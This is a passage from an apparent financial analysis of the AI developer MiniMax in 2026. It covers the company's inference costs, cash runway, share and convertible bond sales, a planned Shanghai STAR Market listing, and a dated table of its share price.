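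MiniMax has tried to limit that cost. M4's attention method stores about a quarter as much data per token as the previous version, and the system moves older cached text from the chips' scarce fast memory to ordinary solid-state drives. This probably helps explain why cached input is cheaper on M4 than on M2.7, although everything else costs more. M4 is a better test of Yun's argument than M2.7 was, because MiniMax is asking customers to pay more for a better model while Chinese rivals are cutting prices. No accounts cover the period since June, so the first solid evidence on margins will come with the annual results, probably in March 2027.

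### Who pays for the losses

So far, investors have funded MiniMax's losses. The company had $1.05 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of 2025 and $1.32 billion six months later, despite a large loss. The January listing raised HK$5.29 billion after costs, or about $680 million. (The HK$4.8 billion reported at the time excludes an extra block of shares.) Bank loans rose by $98 million. Without the listing and the loans, the balance would have fallen by about $500 million.

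That figure is much more than the adjusted loss, because MiniMax also bought equipment and paid suppliers in advance. The figure would have been higher if the company had paid its bills faster. At the end of June it owed suppliers $170.1 million, up from $57.7 million in December.

In July, MiniMax sold 35.6 million new shares at HK$268 each and issued HK$6.5 billion of convertible bonds. The bonds pay no interest, and holders can exchange them for shares at HK$335 each. The two sales raised about $2.03 billion after costs. Adding that to the June balance gives $3.35 billion, which fits management's statement in August that the company had more than $3 billion.

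TMTPost estimates that $3 billion would last three to five years at the first half's rate of spending, but the planned increase would shorten that. Research at the first-half level until the end of 2027 would cost about $890 million, and the additional spending would bring the total to $2.5 billion. The bonds also fall due in 2027, and all HK$6.5 billion (about $830 million) was still outstanding at the end of October, according to MiniMax's monthly filing, *截至二零二六年十月三十一日止月份之股份發行人的證券變動月報表* (2026). With the shares far below HK$335, holders would do better to take the cash. Research and repayment together would use up nearly all of the $3.35 billion by the end of 2027, unless gross profit grows a lot or MiniMax raises more money.

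In its August circular, MiniMax asked shareholders for permission to issue up to 69.8 million more shares, a fifth of the total at the time. It said it had no concrete plan to use the permission. At the 7 December share price, those shares would have been worth about HK$12 billion ($1.6 billion).

The other source is a listing in Shanghai, for which CITIC Securities has been checking the company's affairs and training its managers in the rules since the end of May. DIGITIMES's *China opens STAR Market pathway for AI model firms amid funding race* (2026) reports that China's securities regulator announced in June that the "fifth listing standard" of the STAR Market, Shanghai's board for technology companies, would cover developers of large language models. Shen (2026), in *Shanghai clarifies IPO path for cash-hungry AI labs racing against US*, says the change is meant for promising AI companies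 that don't yet have much revenue.

By 13 October, CITIC had finished its full investigation of MiniMax and was starting to prepare for the regulator's inspection, according to 东方财富网's *MiniMax更新IPO辅导备案进展* (2026). CITIC also found room for improvement in how MiniMax applied its internal rules. Zhipu, the company behind GLM-5, had already completed this stage and planned to raise up to 15 billion yuan. The October report seems to be MiniMax's latest public step, so in early December the Shanghai listing was still a plan, with no reported application or date.

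### The share price since the spring

MiniMax's shares peaked on 18 March, the day M2.7 came out, and had fallen 87% by 7 December. The prices below come mainly from TMTPost and 东方财富网. The June price is from Stock Analysis' *MiniMax Group Earnings Call Transcripts* (2026), and the last two rows are based on 伊万's *大模型龙头，暴涨超18%* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Price in HK$ | Events around that time |
|---|---|---|
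| 9 January | 345 | First day of trading, after an issue price of 165 |
| 18 March | 1,330 at the peak | Investors were excited about OpenClaw |
| 1 June | Down 15.7% on the day | M3 launched at double M2.7's price |
| 18 June | 497.60 | Up 12% on the day |
| 9 July | About 297 | Early investors became free to sell about 45% of the shares |
| 20 July | 193.10 at the lowest | Moonshot had released Kimi K3 a few days earlier |
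| 26 August | 303 | Half-year results |
| 16 October | 185.10 | CITIC's second progress report |
| 4 December | About 156 | M4 had come out the day before |
| 7 December | 175.20 | MiniMax joined an index of large Chinese companies |

TMTPost connects the fall in MiniMax's shares on 1 June with M3's price. That day was also the first trading day after MiniMax signed the Shanghai agreement, and the prospect of new shares may have worried some investors. The causes of the falls in July are clearer. The shares fell by nearly 18% on the first day early investors could sell, and by about 25% over two days after Kimi K3 appeared.

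东方财富网 lists several reasons for the longer decline, including a shift in competition towards coding, which didn't suit MiniMax's strategy of building video, speech and language models together. It also says MiniMax lost the appeal of being one of very few AI developers whose shares investors could buy. These explanations are plausible but hard to test. Analysts' price targets in August varied widely, from HK$260 at JPMorgan to HK$860 at Goldman Sachs.

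M4 brought the sharpest recovery in the shares, which rose by more than 40% at one point on 4 December and were up another 12% around midday on 7 December. That valued MiniMax at HK$61.8 billion, or about ten times its August ARR, down from about 17 times in late August.
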